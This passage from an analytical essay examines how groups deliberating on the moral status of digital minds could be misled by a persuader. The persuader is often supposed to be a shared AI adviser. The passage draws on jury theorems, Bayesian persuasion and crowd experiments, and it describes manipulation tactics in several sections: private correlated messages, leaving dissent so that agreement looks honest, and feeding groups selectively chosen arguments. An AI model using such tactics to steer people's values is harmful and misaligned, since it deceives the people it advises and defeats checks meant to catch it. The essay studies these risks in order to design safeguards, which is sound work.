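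$$s < \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{p - a}.$$

A crowd with better judgement can therefore withstand an attack that works on more of its members. If people left alone were right 80 per cent of the time, the crowd could tolerate an attack that worked on nearly half of them. At 55 per cent, it could tolerate only one in seven. The formula assumes that the persuader has a single message. If the crowd contained five equal factions, each open to a different message, it could withstand any one message but not all five.

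How organisers divide people into groups also affects whether the right answer wins. Suppose 100 groups of 101 people each take an internal vote, the majority of groups decides the result, and 30 per cent of all the people are susceptible to the attack. If the susceptible people are spread evenly, each group has a 34 per cent chance of being right under attack, and the wrong answer almost certainly wins most of the groups. If they all sit in the same thirty groups, those groups fail, but the other seventy are each right 98 per cent of the time, so the right answer wins. Mixing everyone, which seems the fair way to form diverse groups, can therefore spread a weakness that separation would have contained. But to separate the susceptible people, organisers would have to know who is susceptible to an attack they have not seen.

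In a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability $f$ and otherwise decides alone. Suppose the leader is an AI adviser that everyone shares, and people who decide alone are right 60 per cent of the time. When the adviser is wrong, the share of right votes is $0.6(1-f)$, which drops below one half once $f$ exceeds one sixth. Past that point, the majority vote of a large crowd matches the adviser's answer, whether right or wrong, even though people may still be deciding alone on most questions.

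### Averages and a common shift

Many questions about values have answers on a scale. Groups might say how much weight the interests of a digital mind should have, from 0 for none to 100 for the same weight as a human's, and organisers might average the answers. Scott Page, a social scientist, popularised an equation for this case under the name of the diversity prediction theorem. If $\theta$ is the right answer, $x_i$ the answer of group $i$ and $\bar{x}$ the average of all $n$ answers, then

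$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The crowd's squared error equals the groups' average squared error minus the diversity of their answers. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers.

Suppose the right weight is 40 and three groups answer 20, 45 and 70. Their average is 45, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The groups' average squared error is about 442, and the difference of about 417 is their diversity, the average squared distance of their answers from 45. If a persuader then raises every answer by 15, to 35, 60 and 85, diversity is still about 417, but the crowd's squared error is now 400. A shift common to all the groups moves the average by the same amount, however much the groups disagree. An observer could even be reassured by seeing the same spread of views as before.

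More diversity does not always mean less error, because a change in one group's answer can change both terms on the right side of the equation. If the persuader instead pushes only the third group, from 70 to 100, diversity rises from 417 to 1,117, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 25 to 225. An average also lacks the threshold that protects a majority vote, because any group that moves shifts the average. The median would have stayed at 45 in this case, but it would have moved the full 15 points when all three groups did.

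### Whether diversity beats ability

Page is also known for a stronger claim, usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In a 2004 paper, he and the economist Lu Hong simulated problem-solvers that search for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checks the positions that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher number, and stops when none of its steps helps. A team works in relay, with each member starting where the last one got stuck. Teams of randomly chosen solvers did better on average than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places.

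Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that it was false as stated and trivial once repaired. With a large enough pool of candidates, the team of "best" solvers consists of copies of a single solver. The theorem assumes that this solver will sometimes get stuck, and that wherever the search stops short of the best solution, some solver in the population can improve on it, so a large random team is bound to win. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than of diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer later defended the original interpretation.

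Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right, but the simulation still illustrates how people who get stuck in different places can help one another search. It gives little reason to think diversity protects against a persuader, because every solver reads the numbers on the ring correctly. When one solver finds a higher number, the whole team accepts it as an improvement. Value corruption would change how high the numbers look. If a persuader made one bad position look like the highest on the ring to everybody, a diverse team would be more likely than a uniform one to find it, and would then stay there.

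### When everyone agrees

People who cannot check an answer often judge it by how many advisers agree. But unanimous agreement looks the same whether the advisers are all right or all wrong. This hardly matters if they err independently. Fourteen such advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, would all be wrong on about one question in twenty million.

A small chance of a shared fault changes this. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault has made all the advisers give the same answer, and that this answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If someone with no prior opinion asks the advisers one after another and they all answer X, then X is 96 per cent likely to be right after five advisers, 87 per cent after ten and only 54 per cent after twenty. Twenty independent advisers of this quality would all be right only about once in 1,250 questions, so a shared fault is the more likely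 explanation for their agreement. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues called this the paradox of unanimity in 2016.

The paradox arises only if the shared fault makes people agree more than the truth does. In Dietrich and List's courtroom example, misleading evidence produces the same mixture of votes as good evidence, so a longer run of guilty votes eventually stops raising confidence in guilt but never lowers it. A persuader who knew that organisers distrust unanimity would do best to leave about as many dissenters as an honest discussion would.

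Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much dissent to expect from an honest panel. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. For $K$ independent advisers with accuracy $p$, and $q = 1-p$, the probability of a visible division is

$$1 - q^{K-1}(Kp + q) - p^{K-1}(Kq + p).$$

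The probability of a division, meaning that at least two advisers dissent from the majority, approaches 1 as the panel grows, for any accuracy short of perfection. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time have a correct majority on more than 99.999 per cent of questions, yet users see a division on about 61 per cent of them. If each adviser's accuracy is below 0.8, a division eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at six advisers when accuracy is 0.6 and at fourteen when it is 0.7. Users who treat every division as a sign of failure would therefore distrust many panels that are working well.

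Too little dissent can be more worrying than too much. In simulations of fourteen advisers with accuracy 0.7, Sasahara and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.5 between the advisers' underlying tendencies reduced visible division from 95 to 63 per cent of questions and raised unanimous error to about one question in 66. Real panels may be even less independent, since one audit they cite estimated that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. In experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, which the paper also cites, people, both individually and in small groups, often treated correlated signals as independent.

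A shortage of dissent is still hard to interpret. Easy questions produce agreement without any shared fault, and a panel of unequal advisers can too. Correlation can even increase division. Sasahara and colleagues constructed a panel of four positively correlated advisers that divides on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 26 per cent for independent advisers of the same accuracy. Their test needs an estimate of each adviser's accuracy, and they restrict it to questions with a factual answer. Organisers of the hundred groups could try it on factual questions about animals or computers, where they can check the answers, but a normal amount of dissent on those questions would not rule out an attack aimed only at the moral question.

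## Models of a persuader facing a varied audience

The calculations so far assumed an attack with a fixed probability and strength. A persuader could instead study the audience and choose what each part of it hears. Economists have modelled this under rules that seem to favour the audience. The persuader cannot falsify evidence, and the listeners know how the persuader selects what to reveal. The persuader can still win much of the time, and differences among the listeners sometimes make this easier.

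### A persuader who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked when one person can persuade another to change her action. In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to convict only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In the version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty.

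Without evidence, the judge acquits. If the prosecutor orders a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better by committing in advance to a blurrier investigation, which always gives an incriminating result if the defendant is guilty and gives one with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. The probability of an incriminating result is then

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6.$$

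Half of these results come from guilty defendants, so the judge is barely willing to convict. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The judge is no worse off than with no evidence, because she now convicts an innocent 30 per cent of defendants instead of acquitting the guilty 30 per cent. Her average belief in guilt is also still 0.3, since it is 0.5 in six cases out of ten and 0 in the other four. A persuader cannot shift the average belief of a listener who understands how the evidence was selected, but can make her belief just reach the threshold for the desired decision as often as possible. If the judge required a probability of guilt $t$ above 0.3 before convicting, the prosecutor could obtain a conviction with probability $0.3/t$.

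### Setting coalitions against one another

A group can do worse than the judge. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows this with three voters who decide by majority on a politician's proposal. The proposal would give one voter a gain of 1.1 and each of the other two a loss of 1. Nobody knows who would gain, and each voter is equally likely to be the one. Each therefore expects to lose 0.3, so all three would reject the proposal. It would also fail if they knew who would gain, because the two losers would outvote the winner.

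The politician sets up a public inquiry that truthfully names one of the two losers, chosen at random. If it names the third voter, the first two each have an even chance of being the winner, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes in favour. The same reasoning applies whichever voter is named, so the proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

Three voters with identical interests would have been safer. If all three gained 1.1 in one case out of three and lost 1 otherwise, the politician could get the proposal passed at most 70 per cent of the time, and the voters would lose nothing on average. The politician can build a new majority out of each result because the voters' interests differ. Alonso and Câmara also construct a case in which the voters would all agree if they knew the truth, but partial information divides them and leaves a majority worse off.

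A persuader might be able to use a similar approach on the hundred groups, truthfully telling each coalition that a policy on digital minds spares the concerns its members care about most while revealing little about the rest. But the model assumes that all the voters start with the same beliefs and agree on what each result means. Groups with very different moral outlooks may do neither, and a persuader who misjudges how they will interpret a message could lose votes by sending it.

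### How a unanimity rule can help

Suppose three groups are deciding whether to protect a kind of digital mind. They agree that protection is right if the minds can suffer and wrong if they can't, and each group starts out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that the minds can suffer. The first group would approve protection if that probability reached 0.4, the second at 0.5, and the third only at 0.75. A persuader controls the research and wants protection approved whether or not the minds can suffer.

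Under majority rule, the persuader needs the second group's approval and wins with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Half of those approvals are mistaken. Under unanimity, the persuader also needs the third group's approval, so the probability of winning falls to $0.3/0.75 = 0.4$, and mistaken approvals fall from 30 to 10 per cent of all cases. The groups still approve protection whenever the minds can suffer. The persuader has to commission better research to satisfy the most sceptical group, and everyone benefits from that research.

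Alonso and Câmara prove that under a unanimity rule no voter is worse off, on average, than if the persuader had provided no information. They also find that if voters rank the possible situations in the same order, and a majority would reject the proposal without further evidence, a majority does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under a simple majority. These results give some reason to require ninety groups out of a hundred to approve, rather than fifty-one.

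A stricter rule can also block good proposals. Under unanimity, one group that rejects every proposal regardless of the evidence could veto them all. A persuader who wants to prevent change would need to win over only one group, so unanimity protects values only against attacks that aim at change.

### Private messages

In the models so far, the persuader addresses everyone at once. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who can commit to a private signal for each receiver and whose payoff depends on which receivers adopt a product. Private signals let the sender choose how the receivers' mistakes coincide.

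If all three groups have the judge's threshold of one half and the majority decides, the persuader wins 60 per cent of the time with public reports. With private reports, the persuader sends all three groups a favourable report if the minds can suffer. If they cannot, then nine times in fourteen the persuader picks two groups at random and sends favourable reports only to them. Each group still receives a false favourable report with probability 3/7 when the minds cannot suffer, so each is as willing to believe a favourable report as the judge was. But the persuader no longer sends a false report to a third group whose vote isn't needed, and so wins 75 per cent of the time.

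With $n$ groups of this kind, of which $m$ must agree, the persuader's chance of winning is

$$0.3 + 0.3\,\frac{n}{m}.$$

For a hundred groups, the figure is 89 per cent if 51 must agree, 63 per cent if 90 must, and 60 per cent if all must, in which case private messages bring no advantage. The groups are identical, so the advantage comes from keeping their messages separate, not from differences among them.

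The groups would expose the scheme if they compared their reports. In the three-group version, the reports differ only if the minds cannot suffer, so any two groups that found a discrepancy would know that the minds cannot suffer. Organisers who keep groups apart to stop them passing on errors also stop them from finding the discrepancy. The organisers could find it if they read the reports as well as the conclusions.

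The calculation also assumes that each group votes for whatever it believes. *Persuading Strategic Voters* shows that under the persuader's best private scheme, voting sincerely in this way is not in any voter's interest. With three groups, one group's vote for protection changes the result only if exactly one other group votes the same way, and that happens only if the minds cannot suffer. A group that worked this out would ignore its favourable report. The persuader can prevent this by ensuring that no single vote is decisive. With a hundred groups, this means deceiving 52 instead of 51, which lowers the chance of winning only from 89 to 88 per cent.

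Differences among voters help a private persuader too. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) study majority votes in which voting for the sender's preferred action places a heavier personal burden on some voters than on others. Under the sender's best scheme, voters with lighter burdens are more likely to vote for the action when it is wrong. An earlier version of the work, Chan, Li and Wang's *Discriminatory Persuasion* (2015), explains that voters could belong to several winning coalitions and cannot tell from their private messages which one they are in. However, the sender cannot guarantee success if no voter, deciding alone, would choose the action without persuasion.

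In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) show that a persuader can produce any outcome they want in a large majority vote, including the wrong answer every time, by sending voters private messages with correlated errors. The voters also have private evidence of their own, and without a persuader the vote almost always gives the result that full information would give, as in the jury theorem. A public message or private messages with independent errors cannot change that result.

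The scheme relies on voters thinking about when their votes matter. The sender almost always tells everyone the truth, but on rare occasions sends a few people the opposite of the truth and the rest an empty message. A voter's choice matters only if the other votes are tied, and a tie is much more likely when most people have learned nothing. So a voter who receives a clear message reasons that, if her vote matters, the message is probably false, and she votes against it. Since the messages are nearly always true, the majority is nearly always wrong. In one numerical example, a sender gets 11 voters to elect a fixed policy with probability 93 per cent. In another, manipulation almost always succeeds with 199 voters, even though 40 per cent vote sincerely.

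This seems a smaller danger to the hundred groups than the simpler private scheme. People who have spent a year working out what they value will mostly report what they think, without asking what they should say if everyone else were tied. Groups that took the messages at face value would nearly always hear the truth. Heese and Lauermann also prove that the same messages allow another equilibrium in which the right answer wins. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that more sophisticated voters are safer.

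### Who hears about which results

Listeners who know how a persuader selects evidence can allow for it, but most people do not know. Philosophers have used models of scientists who share results across a network to study what happens when listeners lack this knowledge.

In the basic model, which Kevin Zollman took from the economists Bala and Goyal, each scientist chooses between two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than the old one. In each round, they test whichever treatment they favour, share the results with their neighbours in the network and update their beliefs. If they all come to favour the old treatment, nobody tests the new one again, and the mistake becomes permanent.

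Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it takes longer to reach the right conclusion. In a fully connected community, everyone hears about an early run of bad luck with a new treatment, so everyone may give up on it. In a sparse network, some scientists never hear about it and keep testing. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. It is the best argument from these models for keeping groups apart, since someone has to keep working on a correct minority view after most people have lost interest.

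*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, showed that the effect is fragile. It appears only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, small studies or little difference between the treatments. Moral questions are hard, but the model also assumes that acting on a view produces honest data about whether it is right, and nobody can run a trial to test whether digital minds matter morally.

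In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) added a propagandist and a group of policy makers to the model. The propagandist is based on the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The policy makers run no tests, begin by doubting the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only those that favour the old treatment. The results are all real, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists. Yet in many simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

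The propagandist can mislead policy makers using only the chance variation in small studies. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26 per cent of studies will make it look worse than the old one. Twenty scientists would then produce about five such studies per round. A policy maker who listens to two scientists would receive their two results and about five unfavourable ones from the propagandist. If each study had a thousand patients, fewer than one in a thousand would be misleading, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share.

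If policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, a larger scientific community often makes things worse because it supplies the propagandist with more misleading results. Slow debate, which protects the scientists in Zollman's model, can hurt the policy makers by giving the propagandist more time. A year of reflection on a huge literature could expose the hundred groups to both problems if a persuader brought them every respectable argument for one side and left them to find the other side's arguments by chance. All the groups would share this persuader even if each also had different sources of its own.

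The policy makers in the model update by Bayes' rule but mistakenly treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample. Someone who knew that the propagandist had seen twenty studies and shared the only five unfavourable ones could infer that the other fifteen were favourable. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might adjust for filtering or consult more scientists directly, though they cite other work in which sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources led to lasting polarisation.

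### Good reasoners in bad groups

Scientists can each act sensibly in dropping a new treatment after a run of failures, and their community can still end up wrong about it. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue that this problem is quite general. They define four criteria of rational inquiry and prove that, under these criteria, individuals can count as rational when their group does not, and vice versa. A stubborn scientist who keeps testing an unpromising treatment may judge the evidence poorly but still save the community from giving up too soon.

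Training every member of the hundred groups to reason well would therefore not guarantee that the groups reason well together. But this does not justify recruiting stubborn people. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism towards claims that a real group succeeded because its members were irrational, and argue that what looks like irrationality may be a form of cooperation. Stubborn people would also hold on to a corrupted value as firmly as a sound one.

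### Arguments that listeners cannot check

In all these models, the facts limit what the persuader can say. The prosecutor must report what the investigation found, and the propagandist shares only real studies. If the prosecutor could assert guilt without evidence, a rational judge would ignore the claim and always acquit, as *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out. The advance promise may matter less than it seems. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives conditions under which a persuader who can hide unfavourable experiments does as well as one who has committed to reveal everything.

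Philosophical arguments fall between evidence and bare assertion, because listeners can check them but not perfectly. Suppose that a persuader's conclusion is right 30 per cent of the time, and that there is then a sound argument for it, which the listeners accept. Otherwise the persuader invents a faulty argument, and the listeners miss the fault with probability $q$. The conclusion of an argument that survives their check is right with probability

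$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

This is above one half only if $q$ is below 3/7. Listeners who miss more than 3/7 of the faults should not accept the persuader's conclusions, even when they can find nothing wrong with the arguments. They would be safe from the faulty arguments but would learn nothing from the sound ones.

Overestimating their ability to find faults is the greater danger. If they think they catch 80 per cent of faulty arguments but really catch 10 per cent, they will accept the persuader's conclusion 93 per cent of the time, and about two thirds of those acceptances will be mistakes. Their success against human persuaders would be a poor guide to $q$ if an AI system had selected the arguments.

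Diversity could help expose a faulty argument even when most groups accept it. If a hundred groups hear the same faulty argument and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the fault, about ninety will accept the conclusion and ten will reject it. At least one group will almost certainly have found the fault, and the others may be able to see it once it is pointed out. The organisers would have to read the ten groups' objections instead of just counting their votes. A persuader could make this harder by giving each group a different faulty argument, so that exposing one would not expose the others, or by inventing equally convincing objections to sound arguments.

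## Experiments on crowds that see each other's answers

Psychologists can measure how contact between people affects their combined accuracy if they ask questions with known answers. Participants usually guess a number. The average of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses, an effect called the wisdom of crowds. Francis Galton described it in 1907, using guesses at the weight of an ox. The effect depends on individual errors cancelling out, so it should weaken when people copy one another. Contact has weakened it in some experiments but has made crowds more accurate in others.

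### Agreement without accuracy

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. They learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on two more, and saw every member's answers on the other two.

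When students saw other people's answers, the spread of answers shrank sharply, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up about one place further from the middle of the twelve ranked answers. Even so, the students grew more confident than they did when they answered without information about the others.

An individual student had some reason to be more confident in the later answer. By the equation that Page popularised, if a crowd's diversity falls and its error stays the same, its members must on average have moved closer to the truth. But an outsider would have been wrong to treat twelve similar answers as twelve confirmations, because the middle of the group was no nearer the truth than before.

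Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that seeing only each other's numbers had given people too little information. They let groups of eight to ten students see one another's estimates and discuss each question online for 90 seconds. The students' second answers were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of 16 questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. These gains were in individual accuracy, though, which people can improve just by moving towards the middle of their group's estimates, as they did in Zurich.

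### Who moves towards whom

Influence improves a crowd's average when the people nearer the truth move less than the others, but it can also worsen the average or leave it unchanged. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 110, 150 and 190, so that their average is 150. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 130, 150 and 170, which are closer together but still average 150. If the person who guessed 110 has good reasons and stays put while the others move, the average falls to about 143. If only the person who guessed 190 stays put, it rises to about 157.

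They did move less in an online experiment reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017). Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of people in a photograph wearing hats, and answered each question three times. In thirteen decentralised networks of 40 people, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours between rounds. In thirteen centralised networks of the same size, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. Another 320 people revised their answers alone.

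Becker and his co-authors measured errors in standard deviations of people's first answers. In the decentralised networks, the error of the average answer fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and it fell in twelve of the thirteen networks. It barely changed among people who worked alone, from 0.69 to 0.68. The decentralised networks became slightly more accurate even though their answers became less diverse, with the spread falling from 0.96 to 0.55. People with larger errors tended to make larger revisions, even after accounting for how far their first answers were from their neighbours'.

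In the centralised networks, people moved towards the central person's answer. When that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Organisers could not have prevented this by choosing a reliable person for the centre, because people's accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted their accuracy on another.

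The screen looked the same in both kinds of network, so the 39 people could not tell that their "average" came from one person. Groups that consult copies of one AI model could be in a similar position if they think they are hearing several opinions. In a later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

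The effect of influence also depends on how the first answers are distributed, according to the title of *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022). In Zurich, a few enormous guesses raised the average first answer about murders to 838, although the median was 170 and the truth was 198. Seeing averages inflated in this way led people with low guesses to raise them towards the truth. Lorenz and his co-authors attribute the slight improvement in their groups' accuracy to this effect, which did not depend on anyone's knowledge of crime.

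### Small groups that talk before anyone averages

The experiment most like the proposed safeguard took place at a public event in Buenos Aires in 2015. Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, 2017). People first answered alone, then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each.

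The researchers had complete records for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. In a later laboratory session with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average answer of everyone in the auditorium.

Four answers can beat thousands if the thousands share a bias. If $n$ independent answers have a shared bias $b$ and a variance $v$, the expected squared error of their average is

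$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

Adding people reduces the error from scatter in their guesses, but not the error from a bias they share. Suppose individuals guess 50 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The average of 1,400 guesses will typically be wrong by about 50 metres. If groups that have talked are only 15 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 40 metres, the average of four groups' answers will typically be wrong by about 25 metres. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers.

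This is an argument against keeping every deliberator alone, since conversation reduced a bias that adding more independent individuals could not have removed. Keeping the groups separate also helped. After the discussions, answers within each group were closer together, while the averages of different groups were further apart. Drawing each revised answer from a different group gave 26 per cent less error, on average, than drawing the same number of answers from people who had talked together. Discussion within groups and separation between them therefore worked well together, which is the best experimental support in this literature for using separate groups.

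The conversations seem to have helped because people reasoned about the problem. In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in chatrooms with 125 groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had about 40 per cent less error than the averages of their members' first answers. Groups tended to do better when they built an estimate from parts, such as treating the Eiffel Tower as a hundred storeys of 3.5 metres each, than when they pooled their initial numbers. That association was weak, but in a second experiment with 240 people, groups told to break the problem down did better than groups told to combine their first guesses.

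A hundred groups could reason this way and still all be wrong if one adviser gave them the same wrong height for a storey. Members who had climbed stairs might catch that mistake. They would have less experience to draw on if the adviser gave them all the same wrong way of dividing up the moral importance of a digital mind.

### Forecasters who share a method or a team

Guessing a number in a minute is very different from reflecting for a year. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world events, is somewhat closer, because some of its thousands of volunteers worked in teams and could see one another's forecasts. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, October 2026) reanalysed the answers of 6,608 forecasters to 497 questions with known outcomes.

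Forecasters can be wrong together without any contact, because some questions are hard for everyone. Three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Beaumaster and Schrater looked for further causes of shared error by comparing people who shared a type of training or a team with people who did not. They adjusted for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's general accuracy.

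The project assigned training at random. Two people with the same training were wrong together no more often than two people with different training (ratio 1.00, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.006). Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams in the same year. For three people, the ratio was 1.21.

The comparison separates the effect of sharing a method from the effect of seeing each other's forecasts. Training taught people the same method without showing them one another's forecasts. Teammates could see each other's forecasts, so one person's mistake on a question could spread to the rest of the team. If the shared method had caused the excess errors, they would have appeared among people with the same training.

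The result for training is firmer than the result for teams because training was randomly assigned and team membership may not have been. If people who read the same newspapers ended up on the same team, they might have missed the same events without seeing one another's forecasts. Adjusting for general accuracy would not rule this out, since two equally good forecasters can have the same gaps in their knowledge. Beaumaster and Schrater also chose these analyses after seeing the data. Training in forecasting differs from training in a moral theory, which could push everyone who learned it towards the same answer about digital minds.

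An excess of 15 per cent is small but not negligible. If two teammates each have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong on a question, they would both be wrong 10.35 per cent of the time, instead of the 9 per cent expected if their errors were independent. With the resulting error correlation of about 0.06, even a very large team would be worth only about sixteen independent forecasters. Navajas and colleagues cite earlier work from the same project in which discussion made forecasters more accurate, so sharing a channel can still be worthwhile.

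### Counting the same information twice

People who combine several opinions need to notice when those opinions overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people do. Participants earned money for accurately estimating an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of it. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one from another computer.

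Suppose the computers' estimates are 100, 60, 60 and 60. The second set of participants would see 100, 80, 80 and 80. Someone who averages these gets 85, while someone who works out the original estimates and averages those gets 70. The average of 85 gives the first computer five eighths of the weight, although it supplied only a quarter of the information.

Many participants made this mistake even though they knew how the reports were produced, while others corrected for the overlap. Most could do the necessary arithmetic, and directing their attention to the original estimates improved their answers considerably. In ordinary life nobody explains the overlap, so a group that hears the same claim from its adviser, a newspaper and a visiting expert may not learn that all three got it from one AI model.

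The students in Zurich may have grown more confident for a similar reason. By the third round, the answers they saw had already been influenced by those shown in the second, and so partly by each student's own earlier guess. A student who took the narrowing spread of answers as new evidence was partly counting the same guesses again.

### When nobody can look up the answer

Influence improved Becker's decentralised crowds because people with better answers changed them less. Nobody can check whether this also happens with moral questions. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, proposed improving a crowd's estimate by using people's resistance to influence, on the idea that those who resist tend to know more. On a question about values, the same rule could give extra weight to fanatics, or to people a persuader had already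 made certain.

Lorenz and colleagues expected people to follow one another even more when a question has no settled answer. They cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, and almost any song of average quality could become a hit. Each listener was in one of several separate copies of the same music market, and different songs did well in different copies. If moral opinions spread this way, separation would keep an opinion that caught on by chance in one group from becoming everyone's, but the number of groups that held an opinion would still not show that it was sound.

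None of these experiments deliberately included a persuader who wanted the crowd to be wrong. In Zurich, students earned money only for accuracy, so they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Some still entered absurdly large numbers for fun, sometimes to see how far they could move the group's average, and the researchers deleted four such answers. One member of a group of twelve can raise the average by 100 by adding 1,200 to their own answer.

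An observer would easily spot an answer like that. A persuader could attract less notice by making a few people with ordinary-looking wrong answers too confident to revise them. In the example with three people, the average rose from 150 to 157 because the person furthest from the truth would not revise their answer. This can happen in a network with no centre, and neither the others nor an outside observer could tell whether that person was stubborn or well informed.

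## Experiments on groups that discuss

People who see only one another's numbers cannot tell a stubborn person from a well-informed one. In a discussion they can ask for reasons, which sometimes makes a group much wiser than its members and sometimes only makes the members surer of what they already thought.

### Why groups move further the way they lean

Group polarization is the tendency of a group to end a discussion further in the direction its members already leaned. The members' views usually move closer together as their average shifts. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of people who rate how likely a product is to reach a sales target, on a scale from zero to eight. A group whose median answer before talking is six will usually settle on seven, and a group whose median is three will usually settle on two.

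Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion polarizes groups. One is that members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side, so most of the new arguments they hear support what they already believe. The other, social comparison, is that people want the rest of the group to think well of them, so they move towards whatever view seems to be in favour. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur maintained that persuasive arguments alone adequately explain polarization. Their critics, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, thought that comparison motivates people to change their views and that arguments make it easier for them to do so.

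Vinokur and Burnstein pointed out in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978) that evenly divided groups can be used to test the two explanations. Comparison should move the two camps further apart, whereas exchanging arguments should bring them closer together, because each camp has most to learn from the other. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore list the 1978 experiment among several in which divided groups drew together. These results favour the persuasive-arguments explanation, although a 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute.

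People may also persuade themselves by repeatedly stating their attitudes. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies supporting the idea that this repetition causes part of the shift. If so, an AI adviser that kept asking its users to restate a view might strengthen it without giving them any new arguments.

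### How one argument pool moves separate groups

Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments about whether the interests of digital minds should count, seven for and three against. Each person knows three of the ten, picked at random, and leans towards the side that more of those three support. About 82 per cent of people start out in favour.

If people in groups of six share everything they know, a typical group will hear about nine of the ten arguments. On average, one person knows 1.2 more arguments for than against, while a group hears about 3.5 more. If conviction grows with this difference, the group polarizes. More than 99.9% of groups would hear more arguments for than against, so a hundred groups that had no contact with each other would very probably all give the same answer.

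This could be an improvement if seven to three is the true balance of reasons, because discussion would then have corrected the 18 per cent of people who happened to know three unrepresentative arguments. But if the pool is lopsided because nobody has yet written down some of the arguments against, all hundred groups lack those arguments.

A persuader can move all the groups by publishing arguments, without speaking to any of them. Suppose eight new arguments against are published, just as strong as the others, and each person now knows three of the eighteen. About two thirds of people would start out against. After discussion, roughly 85 of the hundred groups would have heard more arguments against than for. Larger groups would do worse because they would uncover more of the pool.

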